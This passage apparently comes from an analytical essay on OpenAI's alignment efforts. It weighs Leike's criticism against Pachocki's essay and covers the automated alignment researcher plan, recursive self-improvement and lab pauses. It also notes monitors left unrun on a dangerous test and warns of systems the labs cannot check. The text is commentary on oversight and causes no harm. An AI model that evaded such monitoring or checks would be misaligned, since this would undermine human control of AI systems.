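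Whether this vindicates Leike depends on why the work fell short. Pachocki did not blame OpenAI's priorities, and he wrote about every lab, including Anthropic, where Leike now helps lead alignment research. He knows much less about other companies' unpublished work than about OpenAI's. Still, if Anthropic has not solved these problems with Leike on its staff, more GPUs for his old team would probably not have solved them either. Pachocki thought researchers were unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise any time soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

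Other labs' similar failures do not excuse OpenAI. Leike never claimed that its rivals were doing better. He wrote that the company should put more effort into hard problems, and it could have done that whether or not others did. Some of the problems in 2026 were also not hard in Pachocki's sense. OpenAI knew how to run its monitors on a dangerous test and didn't do it, whereas no lab knows how to guarantee that a model's values will carry over to new situations.

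Pachocki also described choices that had helped create the situation. OpenAI had concentrated its research on a few directions that improved with more compute, because its leaders thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier. It was now steering towards recursive self-improvement for the same reason, although he did not think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, admired the essay's frankness but objected that if OpenAI can choose which abilities to develop first, it could make its models better at mathematics or medicine instead of at building AI. He thought competition was pushing the company towards the latter.

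According to Pachocki, OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. The Superalignment team proposed something very similar in 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team but kept its central idea, which counts against the view that the company's leaders had stopped believing in the approach. Leike had expected an automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by the summer of 2026, but in September 2026 Pachocki was still describing one as something OpenAI had to build.

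The essay also bears on Brundage's second question, whether OpenAI was on track. Pachocki thought that at full speed the labs would soon be building systems they could not check, but that alignment and monitoring might catch up if the labs slowed down. By then OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, on 28 August, after pausing it for a few weeks. That pause and the two delays Kolter described suggest that the company will sometimes wait.
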